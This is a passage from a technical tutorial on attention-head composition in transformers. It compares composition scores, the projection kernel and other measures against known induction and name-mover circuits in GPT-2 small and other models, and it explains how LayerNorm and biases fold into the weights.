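Subtracting an average doesn't correct for chance variation between pairs, and that variation does depend on the singular values. If each head has 64 equally strong directions, the formula averages 4,096 squared cosines, and nearly all random pairs score within 3 per cent of 0.036. If one direction dominates each head, the score is close to a single cosine, and about one random pair in 20 scores above 0.07. Among the 144 pairs in the ARENA checkpoint, about seven would score that high by chance. A better baseline for a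 particular pair comes from applying many random rotations to the earlier head's output and recomputing the score each time, because rotation leaves both heads' singular values unchanged.

### One strong direction can outscore 64 equal ones

Suppose head $b$ reads from the same 64 directions that head $a$ writes to, and every direction is equally strong. Each of the 64 matching pairs has a weight of $1/64^2$, so the squared score is 1/64 and the score is 0.125. This is only an eighth of the maximum, even though head $b$ reads everything that head $a$ writes.

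Now suppose the heads share only one direction, which is 100 times as strong in each head as any other. This direction has 99.4 per cent of the weight in both heads, so the score is 0.99, even though the other 63 directions of head $a$ are orthogonal to everything head $b$ reads.

The composition score tends to be lower for connections that use many directions, which probably include the one students are looking for. A previous-token head has to distinguish tens of thousands of tokens, so it probably needs many directions. With $n$ equally strong directions, its score cannot exceed $1/\sqrt{n}$. A head that passes on a single fact, such as whether a text is in the past tense, can score much higher. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that in the highest-scoring pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, between 10 and 100 of the 4,096 terms typically make up most of the squared score.

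The score can also miss a connection that uses only a few directions. If two heads each have 64 equally strong directions and share one of them, they score 1/64, or 0.016, which is less than half the baseline. They would have to share six to score above it. *Talking Heads* (2024) describes heads that communicate through only a few directions, including a three-dimensional subspace that GPT-2 uses to index the items in a list. The paper decomposes heads by their singular values. A student who does the same can score each part of the earlier head separately, so that the other 63 parts don't dilute the result.

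### The inputs that a model really has

There is a good reason to give strong directions more weight, since a head amplifies whatever it finds along them. The Frobenius norm measures this amplification exactly for one kind of input. If the vectors $x$ vary equally in every direction, so that the average of $x^T x$ is the identity matrix, then

$$E\left[\|xM\|^2\right] = \|M\|_F^2$$

The numerator of the score is then the typical size of a signal that has passed through both matrices. But Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that the vectors inside a transformer do not vary equally in every direction, and the score does not account for the directions in which they vary most.

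For example, suppose head $a$ reads two directions with equal strength and writes them to two others, and head $b$ reads only one of the directions written. The score is $\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 0.71, whatever the text. But if the tokens in a text vary along only one of head $a$'s input directions, head $b$ reads either everything head $a$ writes or none of it, depending on which direction that is.

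The token test in the ARENA notebook largely avoids this problem for layer-0 heads because it multiplies by the embedding matrix, so its inputs are vectors the model uses. It still gives rare tokens as much weight as common ones.

### Same model, different score

Rotating the whole stream, or inserting an invertible matrix $R$ and its inverse between a head's own matrices, leaves the score alone as well as the model's predictions. (A simpler score based only on $W_O^a$ and $W_K^b$ would lose this protection, because $R$ changes those matrices.)

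Stretching a direction of the stream does change the score. In the hand-built circuit, multiply everything head $a$ writes to dimension 4 by 10, and divide by 10 what the keys of head $b$ read from it. Nothing else uses dimension 4, so every attention score and every logit stays the same, and so does the K-composition product. The norms in the denominator do not:

$$\text{K} = \frac{5\sqrt{3}}{\sqrt{10^2 + 1 + 1} \; \times \; 5\sqrt{0.1^2 + 1 + 1}} \approx 0.12$$

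The score has fallen from 0.58 to 0.12, well below the baseline of 0.41, even though the model behaves identically. Yamagiwa and colleagues make the same objection in general terms. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two heads' matrices leaves their product unchanged but usually changes their separate norms. Weight processing, which students often apply before looking at any weights, changes the scores substantially in GPT-2 small.

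### The faulty figure of 2021

The composition figure that Elhage and colleagues originally published was wrong because of a software bug. They had written a library to handle large matrices of low rank efficiently. The library applied the shortcut that works for eigenvalues, replacing a product $AB$ with the much smaller $BA$, to the Frobenius norm as well. A small case shows the error:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad BA = 0$$

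$AB$ has norm 1 and $BA$ has norm 0, although neither has a nonzero eigenvalue. For K-composition, the library should have found the norm of the matrix on the left below, but in effect it used a rearrangement such as the one on the right:

$$W_V^a \, W_O^a \, W_K^b \, (W_Q^b)^T \quad \longrightarrow \quad W_O^a \, W_K^b \, (W_Q^b)^T \, W_V^a$$

The rearranged product puts $(W_Q^b)^T$ next to $W_V^a$, so it also compares what the queries of head $b$ read with what the values of head $a$ read. It is large only if head $a$ writes where the keys of head $b$ read and the queries of head $b$ read the same kind of information that head $a$ copies. An induction head and a previous-token head meet both conditions, since the induction head's queries read the current token's identity and the previous-token head copies a token's identity. Co-author Chris Olah explains in the correction that the faulty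 measure therefore responded very strongly to induction and filtered out other kinds of composition.

The hand-built circuit shows this too. The faulty and correct K scores are both 0.58. In the version adapted for masked text, where head $b$'s queries read the previous-token dimensions, the correct score is still 0.58 but the faulty score is 0.

There is a valid way to avoid forming the large matrix. The squared norm of $M$ is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $MM^T$, and moving a factor from one end of a product to the other does not change its trace. With $C = W_O^a W_K^b$, this gives

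$$\|W_{OV}^a (W_{QK}^b)^T\|_F^2 = \text{tr}\left( (W_V^a)^T W_V^a \; C \; (W_Q^b)^T W_Q^b \; C^T \right)$$

which uses only 64 by 64 matrices once each pair of adjacent factors has been multiplied.

In the corrected figure, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but more heads compose. Most notably, two induction heads also compose with the layer-0 head that attends to the last several tokens. The paper's main conclusion still holds, but its claim that only one layer-0 head takes part in significant composition does not. The bug had hidden other connections, which is partly why the model looked simpler than it was. The correction does not address the remark, made alongside the original figure, that most heads compose less than random matrices.

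The paper's eigenvalue check and its experiment on virtual heads did not depend on the faulty norm. The bug makes the worry about circular reasoning a little more serious, since the faulty score was already biased towards heads whose queries match what the previous-token head copies. But the reply to that worry still holds, because the faulty score doesn't depend on sign either.

### Scores based on rank or on a tighter limit

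Another way to define a score is to start from what its extreme values should mean. A score of 1 should mean that the later head responds to every nonzero vector the earlier head can write, and a score of 0 that it ignores them all. In between, the score should rise smoothly with the overlap. A formula that gives the right extremes is:

$$1 - \frac{\text{dimensions that } a \text{ writes and } b \text{ ignores}}{\text{dimensions that } a \text{ writes}} = \frac{\text{rank of the product}}{\text{rank of } W_{OV}^a}$$

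For the hand-built circuit, this gives 1 for K-composition and 0 for the other two, as a student would hope, but it is useless for trained weights. A head in GPT-2 small writes to 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, and a later head ignores 704. Because 64 and 704 add up to 768, these two subspaces overlap only if some of their directions line up exactly, so almost every pair of heads would score 1, including random ones. Rank also takes only whole-number values, so a rounding error could move a pair from 0 to 1.

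Some researchers have instead kept the numerator of the composition score and changed the denominator to

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2 \tau_i^2}$$

with each head's singular values sorted from largest to smallest. This is the largest value the numerator can take for those singular values. The heads reach it if they share the same directions and rank them in the same order of strength, so two heads that share 64 equal directions now score 1 instead of 0.125. But two heads that share only one dominant direction still score close to 1. The baseline also stops being the same for every pair: it is about 0.29 for heads with 64 equally strong directions and 0.036 for heads with one.

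### The projection kernel

Yamagiwa and colleagues propose measuring only how much two subspaces overlap, ignoring strength. For K-composition, one subspace contains the directions that head $a$ can write, given by $W_O^a$, and the other contains the directions that the keys of head $b$ can read, given by $W_K^b$. This measure doesn't use $W_V^a$ or $W_Q^b$, which affect the composition score.

The overlap depends on the principal angles between the subspaces. The angle $\theta_1$ is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. To find $\theta_2$, repeat the search using only directions at right angles to those already chosen, and continue until there are 64 angles. The projection kernel is the sum of their squared cosines:

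$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i = \|U^T U'\|_F^2$$

The columns of $U$ form an orthonormal basis for one subspace and those of $U'$ for the other, so the kernel can be computed without finding the individual angles. It ranges from 0 to 64. If the subspaces share some directions exactly and are otherwise orthogonal, the kernel equals the number of shared directions, which is 3 for K-composition in the hand-built circuit. It also equals $64^2$ times the squared composition score that the two heads would have if all their singular values were equal.

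For random subspaces in GPT-2 small, the expected kernel is $64^2/768$, or 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. Yamagiwa and colleagues caution against using this distribution to test significance, because real kernels have a noticeably different spread even for the type of pairing closest to the distribution.

The four measures give very different results for simple pairs of heads with 64 directions each in a stream of 768:

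| Heads | Composition score | With tighter denominator | Rank formula | Projection kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share all 64 directions, all equally strong | 0.125 | 1 | 1 | 64 |
| Share one direction, all equally strong | 0.016 | 0.125 | 0.016 | 1 |
| Share one direction, 20 times as strong as the rest | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.016 | 1 |
| Unrelated, all equally strong | 0.036 | 0.29 | 1 | 5.3 |

The kernel does poorly in the third row, where most of what head $a$ writes reaches head $b$. Its value is below the level for unrelated heads because it gives each of 63 faint directions the same weight as the strong one. The kernel is better at finding connections that use many directions, and the composition score is better at finding those that use a few strong ones, so students searching for an unknown circuit have reason to compute both.

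Rewriting the weights can also change the kernel. Suppose one head writes only along the direction $(1, 1)$ and another reads only along it, so their kernel is 1. Stretching the first dimension by 10, as before, changes the writing direction to $(10, 1)$ and the reading direction to $(0.1, 1)$. The model behaves identically, but the cosine between the two directions falls to 0.20 and the kernel to 0.04. In the stretched version of the hand-built circuit, the kernel stays at 3 only because the stretched dimension lies entirely inside both subspaces.

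Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the two measures on `attn-only-2l`, TransformerLens's two-layer model. They used attention on repeated random tokens to label the two strongest previous-token heads in layer 0 and the two strongest induction heads in layer 1. Then they computed both measures for every pair of heads, subtracted the average for 64 pairs of random matrices, set negative results to zero and divided by the largest value.

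For K-composition, the kernel was large for exactly two pairs of heads, each connecting one of the two previous-token heads to the strongest induction head. The composition score was large for one of these pairs and small for the other. Many pairs that ranked low on the kernel had relatively high composition scores.

The kernel clearly does better than the composition score in this model, but the evidence is only two pairs of heads. The head labels come from attention patterns, which do not show which heads depend on each other. Removing each previous-token head in turn and measuring the strongest induction head's attention would test whether it uses both. The other induction head has a small kernel with both previous-token heads, so either it finds its matches another way or the kernel misses a connection too. Dividing by the largest value may also exaggerate the composition score's failure,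 since one very strong pair makes every other pair look weak.

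## Do composition scores find the induction circuit in GPT-2 small?

Researchers identified the induction heads in GPT-2 small from activations before anyone looked for them in its weights, so composition scores can be tested against the known heads. A good score should rank the connections between these heads above most of the 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head. The standard score does this poorly. The projection kernel does better for K-composition, but its main published test only checks which heads appear near the top of the ranking, which is easier than finding the right connections.

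### The answer key

Yamagiwa and colleagues measured every head's attention on 128 sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once. They drew the tokens from the first 20,000 or so in the vocabulary because later entries tend to be rarer. The previous-token score is the average attention to the position one place back, and the induction score is the one used in courses. The five highest scores of each kind are:

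| Previous-token head | Score | Induction head | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | 0.988 | 5.1 | 0.936 |
| 3.7 | 0.533 | 5.5 | 0.927 |
| 6.8 | 0.490 | 6.9 | 0.925 |
| 2.2 | 0.485 | 7.10 | 0.914 |
| 5.6 | 0.422 | 7.2 | 0.849 |

Head 4.11 is by far the clearest previous-token head. Head 2.2, which also appears in most lists of these heads, puts only about half of its attention on the previous token.

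An older list comes from Kevin Wang and colleagues (2023), who studied how GPT-2 small completes a text that names two people and then repeats one of the names. If Alice and Bob go shopping and Bob then hands a drink to someone, the model should answer "Alice", the name that occurs only once. They found a circuit of 26 heads, including the previous-token heads 2.2, 2.9 and 4.11 and the induction heads 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 are not among the ten heads with the highest induction scores on random tokens, so which heads count as induction heads depends partly on the text used to test them.

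Wang and colleagues also established connections, using path patching. They replaced what one head passes to another with its value on a different sentence and measured the effect. The circuit has an example of each kind of composition:

- Previous-token heads feed the keys of induction heads.
- Duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the current token, feed the values of inhibition heads, and so do induction heads.
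- Inhibition heads feed the queries of name movers, which copy a name to the output. Their signal steers the name movers away from the repeated name.

For their own tests, Yamagiwa and colleagues combined the two lists and labelled 36 of the 144 heads, including ten previous-token heads and six induction heads. In 53 of the 60 possible pairings between these two types, the previous-token head is in an earlier layer, so its output could reach the induction head. Attention patterns cannot show which of these 53 pairs the model uses.

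### The standard score in 2024

*Talking Heads* first applied the composition score to whole heads in GPT-2 small. Pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. The paper cites Aaditya Singh and colleagues (2024), who had also found the score extremely noisy outside toy models.

Its researchers then used the singular value decomposition to split each head into 64 parts. They number the parts from zero, strongest first, so 8.6.2 is the third-strongest part of head 8.6. The score of the whole head is related to the scores of its parts in a simple way. If $s_i$ is the score of part $i$ on its own and $p_i$ is its share of the head's total squared strength, then

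$$\text{score}^2 = \sum_i p_i \, s_i^2$$

This average can easily obscure one strong connection. Suppose a head has 64 equally strong parts, of which one scores 0.30 and the others score 0.036, as unrelated heads would. The whole head then scores only 0.052, and ordinary differences between heads could obscure the small gap between 0.052 and 0.036.

Splitting the heads into parts worked well for queries and values. For queries, the score between part 8.6.2 and name mover 9.9 is five standard deviations above the average for the parts of inhibition head 8.6. (With 64 parts, the highest possible is 7.9 standard deviations.) The other inhibition heads also have one dominant part each. For values, two parts of duplicate-token head 3.0 stand out in its connection to inhibition head 7.9.

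These parts affect the model's behaviour. *Talking Heads* measures inhibition as 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated one. For three of the four inhibition heads, removing the best-scoring part lowered this difference by 7 to 14 per cent. Keeping only the best-scoring part of each inhibition head reduced the difference from 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only the strongest part reduced it to 0.04. The inhibition signal is therefore not in the directions that these heads write most strongly, which contribute most to a whole head's score.

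The method recovered two of the circuit's connections but failed on the key-composition connection from previous-token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5, which is the one that courses teach. When the researchers split this connection into parts, no part stood out. They set key composition aside and concentrated on query and value composition.

In an appendix, the researchers use the parts to search for a circuit without running the model. They started from part 7.9.6 and looked for heads that write to it or read from it, and most of Wang and colleagues' circuit stood out. Whole-head scores were much noisier. But the researchers already knew that 7.9.6 carries the inhibition signal, so the search only extended a known circuit.

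The researchers also searched for unknown heads that feed the queries or keys of head 9.9. The highest score went to 8.3.0, a part of head 8.3, which earlier work had not connected with copying. On test sentences, head 8.3 put about 35 per cent of its attention on a noun that suits the current verb, such as "book" after "reading", and about 5 per cent on one that does not. When the researchers added a large multiple of the direction that 8.3.0 writes, head 9.9 attended more to the tokens that 8.3 attends to, but the increase was only from 9 to 12 per cent on average, and it was inconsistent. The weights helped the researchers decide where to look, but the function of head 8.3 remained uncertain after several experiments.

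### The projection kernel in 2026

Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all 9,504 head pairs by the projection kernel, which measures how far two heads' subspaces overlap, and separately by four other measures. They went down each ranking and checked whether the heads in the top pairs were among the 36 labelled ones. Precision is the share of heads seen so far that are labelled, and recall is the share of labelled heads seen so far. The area under the precision-recall curve gives each ranking a single score, with 1 being perfect. A quarter of the heads are labelled, so a random ranking should score roughly 0.25.

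| Measure | Queries | Keys | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 |
| Simple composition score | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 |

The simple composition score applies the usual formula to the output matrix of one head and the query, key or value matrix of the other, and leaves out the heads' other weights. The last two rows show general measures of similarity between matrices.

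The standard composition score does no better than chance for queries and values. It does better for keys, at 0.352, but that is still well below the kernel's 0.451.

The two general measures, Linear CKA and Procrustes similarity, give the best results for values, although neither can detect communication between heads. If everything one head writes were rotated into unrelated directions of the residual stream, a later head could no longer read it, but both scores would stay the same. Linear CKA depends only on the products $W^TW$ for the two weight matrices, which a rotation of the stream leaves unchanged, and Procrustes similarity rotates one matrix to fit the other before comparing them. They must therefore find labelled heads for some other reason. Their strongest pairs are mostly in late layers, where labels are more common (13 of the 36 heads in the last three layers have labels, compared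 with 23 of the 108 in earlier layers).

The areas therefore show how well a measure picks out labelled heads, not how well it finds the connections between them. A pair consisting of a previous-token head and a name mover counts as a success even if the two never interact.

The strongest connections are more informative. Yamagiwa and colleagues drew the top 20 for each kind of composition, 60 in all. With the kernel, 18 of the 60 join two labelled heads, compared with only 3 for the composition score. That is about what random pairs would give, since 6 per cent of all pairs join two labelled heads. Linear CKA reaches 22, so this count has the same weakness as the areas, and it matters which heads are joined.

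For keys, the kernel is high between previous-token heads, such as 4.11 and 5.6, and induction heads. Some of these connections still appear when the diagram shows only the top ten. The composition score also finds some, but fewer. For queries, the kernel picks out connections from inhibition head 8.10 to name mover 9.6 and backup name movers 10.1 and 10.6. None of these appears in the composition score's diagram, even with 30 connections of each kind. All 20 of the kernel's top key connections remain after weight processing, compared with only 4 of the composition score's.

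High kernels also occur outside the induction circuit, though. Head 4.11 has a high kernel with the keys of many later heads, but so does head 4.7, which often attends to its own position and has no known role in induction. Yamagiwa and colleagues gave each head a total for the later heads whose keys overlap more with it than with any other earlier head. Head 4.7 has the highest total, 264, followed by 4.11 with 192. A student who finds a high kernel between 4.11 and 5.5 should therefore compare it with the kernels between 4.11 and other layer 5 heads, and between other earlier heads and 5.5.

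The kernel also misses known connections. Yamagiwa and colleagues note that even the top 30 key connections include none from duplicate-token or induction heads to the inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues found that connection in the values, but the kernel's top 20 value connections miss it too. Only one of them joins two labelled heads, 10.0 and 11.3, which are both involved in copying names.

### Two further models

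Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the test on BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, which have 24 layers each. They took labels from earlier work on the same name task and added heads with high scores on random tokens. About 11 per cent of the heads in BLOOM and 12 per cent in Qwen have labels, so chance is roughly 0.11 and 0.12.

| Model | Measure | Queries | Keys | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | Projection kernel | 0.358 | 0.283 | 0.164 |
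| BLOOM-560M | Composition score | 0.151 | 0.157 | 0.114 |
| BLOOM-560M | Simple composition score | 0.266 | 0.261 | 0.145 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | Projection kernel | 0.247 | 0.369 | 0.137 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | Composition score | 0.140 | 0.275 | 0.156 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | Simple composition score | 0.152 | 0.379 | 0.135 |

The kernel beats the standard score everywhere except for values in Qwen. For keys, the simple composition score nearly matches the kernel in BLOOM and slightly beats it in Qwen. Much of the kernel's improvement over the standard score may therefore come from leaving out the earlier head's value matrix and the later head's query matrix. That is less true in GPT-2 small, where the simple score for keys is only 0.359. Qwen's results for keys rest on less evidence than they seem to, because seven heads in a layer share each key matrix and the test counts that matrix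 seven times.

### Why the kernel might detect the key connection

One possible explanation is that matching tokens takes many dimensions, whereas an inhibition head only has to pass on which of two names to avoid. If so, the key connection should appear as a broad overlap between subspaces, with no dominant part. None of these papers tests this, so what follows is an inference from their results.

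A simple calculation supports the first step. Represent each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens by a unit vector, and let a head's score for two tokens be proportional to the cosine of the angle between them. Every token then matches itself best, even in two dimensions, but the margin can be tiny. For a match to beat the closest other token by 5, it needs roughly the following score:

| Dimensions | Arrangement of tokens | Cosine with closest other token | Score needed for a match |
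|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Evenly spaced on a circle | 0.99999999 | 640 million |
| 8 | Random | 0.96 | 125 |
| 64 | Random | 0.49 | 10 |

Exact matching would be very difficult with only a handful of directions, even though trained models do not place tokens at random and could tolerate confusion between tokens that rarely occur together.

Other results from Yamagiwa and colleagues fit the explanation. They ranked all 10,296 pairs of heads by the similarity of their weights and checked whether pairs of induction heads came first. Only 15 pairs qualify, so a random ranking would get an area of about 0.0015. Using key matrices, the kernel gets 0.685 and the composition score 0.066. This suggests that the induction heads' keys read from very similar subspaces, as expected if they all read a record of the previous token, and that the similarity is much harder to see when a few strong directions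 dominate the measure.

The pattern reverses for previous-token heads in GPT-2 small, where the composition score does better than the kernel, with areas of 0.111 against 0.010 for keys and 0.052 against 0.012 for queries. These heads attend by position, which may need only a few strong directions. BLOOM has no position vectors and instead lowers each attention score according to the distance between the two tokens, so its previous-token heads should not show this advantage. In BLOOM, the kernel is indeed ahead for both keys and queries. However, all of these areas except the 0.685 are small, and each rests on only a few heads.

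The query connections are harder to explain. *Talking Heads* found that inhibition head 8.10 communicates with name mover 9.9 mainly through one component. One shared direction adds at most 1 to the kernel, which is already about 5.3 for unrelated heads, so its effect should be hard to notice. Yet connections from 8.10 to other name movers are among the kernel's top 20, so those heads must share many more directions than the inhibition signal seems to need. The kernel may therefore reflect something else the heads have in common, and the same could be true of 4.11 and 5.5.

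The lack of a dominant part is also weak evidence that the connection is broad, because *Talking Heads* split heads along their own singular directions. If head 4.11 sent its record through only three directions, each a mix of many singular directions, no part would stand out either.

The principal angles between the subspace 4.11 writes to and the subspace the keys of 5.5 read from would help show whether the connection is broad or narrow. For random subspaces of this size, the largest of the 64 cosines is about 0.55. A broad connection should raise many of the cosines above their values for random subspaces, while a narrow one should bring two or three close to 1 and leave the rest unchanged. A student could then remove the shared directions from the input to the keys of 5.5, a few at a time, and measure how quickly the head's induction score falls. This would also show whether the model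 uses the overlap.

### Tracing connections on real prompts

A more recent method gets the key connection right, but it has to run the model. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) runs GPT-2 small once on a prompt, holds its attention patterns and MLP activations fixed, and traces credit for the prediction backwards. At each head, the method divides the credit equally between queries, keys and values, then divides each share among the earlier components in proportion to what they contributed. The trace can also start from any head.

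To test the method, they took 100 prompts of the "Alice and Bob" kind and started from the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. For each starting head, they ranked the heads in earlier layers by the credit they received:

| Starting head | Traced through | Expected source | Median rank | How often found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | Queries | Inhibition head | 1 | 100% |
| Inhibition head | Values | Duplicate-token head | 1 | 95% |
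| Inhibition head | Values | Induction head | 2 | 96% |
| Induction head | Keys | Previous-token head | 3 | 98% |

The method also distinguishes the kinds of composition. In name movers' keys, inhibition heads have a median rank of only 10 and appear in 48 per cent of traces.

These rankings leave out layer 0. Including it lowers the rank of some expected heads, because layer-0 components receive a lot of credit on every prompt. Chen and colleagues suggest that these components act like a constant bias, and they checked this with similar prompts in which no name repeats. In layers 2 to 6, the expected heads appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often on those prompts, while layer-0 components barely changed. But leaving out layer 0 also removes two of the three duplicate-token heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, so the result for duplicate-token heads comes from head 3.0 alone.

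The method uses the same query and key matrices as the composition score, but applies them to the vectors and attention patterns that occur on a particular prompt. This avoids assuming that inputs vary equally in every direction. The result in the table therefore covers one sentence template and, for the key connection, only the second occurrence of the repeated name. Layer 0 also shows that credit is not the same as causal effect.

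Chen and colleagues compared a related measure with ablation. For each earlier component, they calculated how much its contribution to a later head's attention scores varies across source positions, and summed this over all later heads. They then measured the damage from removing the component from the input to later attention layers. In five Pythia models (160 million to 6.9 billion parameters), the two measures ranked components within a layer in much the same order, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.86. This is good evidence that the summed measure reflects a component's overall influence on attention, but not that it identifies individual pairs of components.

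### Ranking tokens instead of measuring size

In *Copy Suppression*, Callum McDougall and colleagues (2024) tested Q-composition without a prompt by checking what head 10.7 responds to across the whole vocabulary. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and makes the word less likely. Its queries should therefore respond to the model's current prediction.

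The test uses a token's unembedding vector as the query, to stand for a prediction of that token, and the effective embeddings of all tokens as the keys. If the rows of $E$ are the effective embeddings, the scores are:

$$W_U^T \, W_{QK}^{10.7} \, E^T$$

In each row, the student finds the rank of the entry for the predicted token itself. A rank of 1 means that predicting "Bob" makes the head attend to "Bob" more than to any other token.

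A rank avoids two weaknesses of the composition score. Stretching a direction of the residual stream changes the score without changing what the model computes, but it leaves every entry of this matrix the same. A rank also has a clear meaning for the head's function, whereas a high composition score could come from any shared direction. However, the test requires a hypothesis about what the earlier heads write, and it does not identify those heads, because any component that promotes "Bob" would produce the same kind of query.

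For the induction circuit, the equivalent is the token test from the ARENA notebook, with 4.11 as the earlier head and 5.5 as the later one. It checks directly whether the connection between the heads matches equal tokens, which neither the composition score nor the kernel can do. In GPT-2 small, the student also has to choose which vectors represent the tokens, because an MLP changes the token embeddings before either head reads the residual stream.

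## LayerNorm, biases and position embeddings

To run the token test on heads 4.11 and 5.5, a student multiplies the matrix that 4.11 writes through by the matrix that the keys of 5.5 read through. GPT-2 small applies LayerNorm between these two matrices, whereas the ARENA checkpoint has nothing between them. The student can include most of LayerNorm in the product, but not its division by the standard deviation.

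### The parts that fold into the weights

For a residual stream vector $x$ with $d$ entries, LayerNorm computes

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu \mathbf{1}}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $x$, $\mathbf{1}$ is a row of $d$ ones, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ are learned vectors, and all 12 heads in a layer share them.

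Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by the fixed matrix $C = I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}^T\mathbf{1}$. Multiplying by the gain is the same as multiplying by $D_\gamma$, a diagonal matrix with $\gamma$ on its diagonal. A query is then

$$q = \text{LN}(x)\,W_Q + b_Q = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, x \, (C D_\gamma W_Q) + (\beta W_Q + b_Q)$$

Weight processing stores the two brackets as a new matrix and a new bias. It does the same for keys and values:

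$$W_Q' = C D_\gamma W_Q, \qquad W_K' = C D_\gamma W_K, \qquad W_V' = C D_\gamma W_V$$

$$b_Q' = \beta W_Q + b_Q, \qquad b_K' = \beta W_K + b_K, \qquad b_V' = \beta W_V + b_V$$

In practice, $D_\gamma$ multiplies each row of a weight matrix by one entry of the gain, and $C$ then subtracts each column's mean. The gain enters the OV circuit once, on the side that reads, but it enters the QK circuit twice, because both queries and keys read through LayerNorm:

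$$W_{OV}' = C D_\gamma W_{OV}, \qquad W_{QK}' = C D_\gamma W_{QK} D_\gamma C$$

*Further comments*, a set of notes on how TransformerLens processes weights, argues that it never makes sense to treat the gain and the matrix after it as separate objects. It also points out that every component that reads the stream first subtracts the mean, so no component uses the direction in which all entries are equal. Weight processing can therefore remove that direction from everything that writes to the stream, for example by replacing $W_O$ with $W_O C$. This leaves GPT-2 small with 767 usable dimensions. The argument does not apply to the ARENA checkpoint, whose heads read the stream without LayerNorm.

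Only the division by $\sigma$ is left. It is nonlinear, since doubling $x$ also doubles $\sigma$ and leaves the result unchanged. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean but has the same division.

### What the division does to an attention score

Leaving biases aside for the moment, the attention score for destination $i$ and source $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i \, W_{QK}' \, x_j^T}{\sigma_i \, \sigma_j \, \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

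The destination's scale $\sigma_i$ divides every score in a row by the same number, so it acts like a temperature and does not change the order of the sources. If two sources score 6 and 4, the first gets 88 per cent of their combined attention. If $\sigma_i$ doubles, the scores become 3 and 2, and the first source's share falls to 73 per cent.

The source's scale $\sigma_j$ is different for each source, so it can change the order. Let the stream at $j$ be $e_j + r_j + m_j$, where $e_j$ is the embedding, $r_j$ is the record from a previous-token head and $m_j$ is everything else. The K-composition term is then

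$$\frac{e_i \, W_{QK}' \, r_j^T}{\sigma_i \, \sigma_j \, \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad \sigma_j^2 = \frac{\|e_j\|^2 + \|r_j\|^2 + \|m_j\|^2}{d}$$

if the three parts have mean zero and are at right angles. A larger $m_j$ weakens the previous-token head's effect on the key, even if the later head reads nothing in $m_j$.

For example, take a stream of four numbers that stores each quantity as a pair of opposite numbers, so that the mean is always zero. The first pair holds the record of the previous token, and the second pair holds something the induction head ignores. The head's key is the first number, and its query is 5, which already includes the destination's scale and $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. Source B is the correct one, and source C matches by accident:

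| Source | Residual stream | Score without division | $\sigma_j$ | Score with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7, −7, 1, −1 | 35 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 5, −5, 5, −5 | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| B, after another component writes there | 7, −7, 17, −17 | 35 | 13 | 2.7 |

At first, B gets 88 per cent of the attention shared between B and C. After another component writes to the second pair at B, C has the larger score and B's share falls to 9 per cent. The record at B and the weights of both heads have not changed, so B would still rank first in an analysis of the weights alone.

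Such reversals are probably uncommon in GPT-2, because $\sigma$ varies little between most positions. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* treats LayerNorm as linear there because its scale stays between 0.15 and 0.175. In that range, if a source's score before division by $\sigma$ is positive and more than 17 per cent above another's, it will still be higher after division.

The first position is an exception. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer et al., 2025) reports that in GPT-2 Medium, the length of the stream vector at the first position jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3, and is typically close to ten times the length at other positions. After LayerNorm's division, the vector there consists mostly of the large component added in layer 3. If that component is similar in every text, later heads compute nearly the same key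 at the first position whatever the token, which would suit heads that attend there by default.

*Further comments* advises treating the scale as a constant unless the circuit under study makes up a good fraction of the stream's length. Removing a part that supplies half of the squared length makes the rest 41 per cent larger, as in the earlier example, but removing a part that supplies a tenth makes the rest only about 5 per cent larger. A record's effect also levels off as the record grows. Doubling a record that is a tenth as long as the rest of the stream raises its share of the key by 97 per cent, but doubling one that is twice as long as the rest raises its share by only 8 per cent.

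Researchers often record $\sigma$ at each position on a prompt and hold those values fixed. The score then splits exactly into terms, as in the two-layer model, but only for that prompt.

### Biases that cancel and biases that remain

With biases included, the score before scaling by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ has four terms:

$$q_i k_j^T = \frac{x_i W_{QK}' x_j^T}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b_Q' (x_j W_K')^T}{\sigma_j} + \frac{x_i W_Q' (b_K')^T}{\sigma_i} + b_Q' (b_K')^T$$

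The last two terms do not involve the source $j$. They add the same amount to every score in a row, so the softmax cancels them. A student can therefore set a head's key bias to zero without changing any attention pattern.

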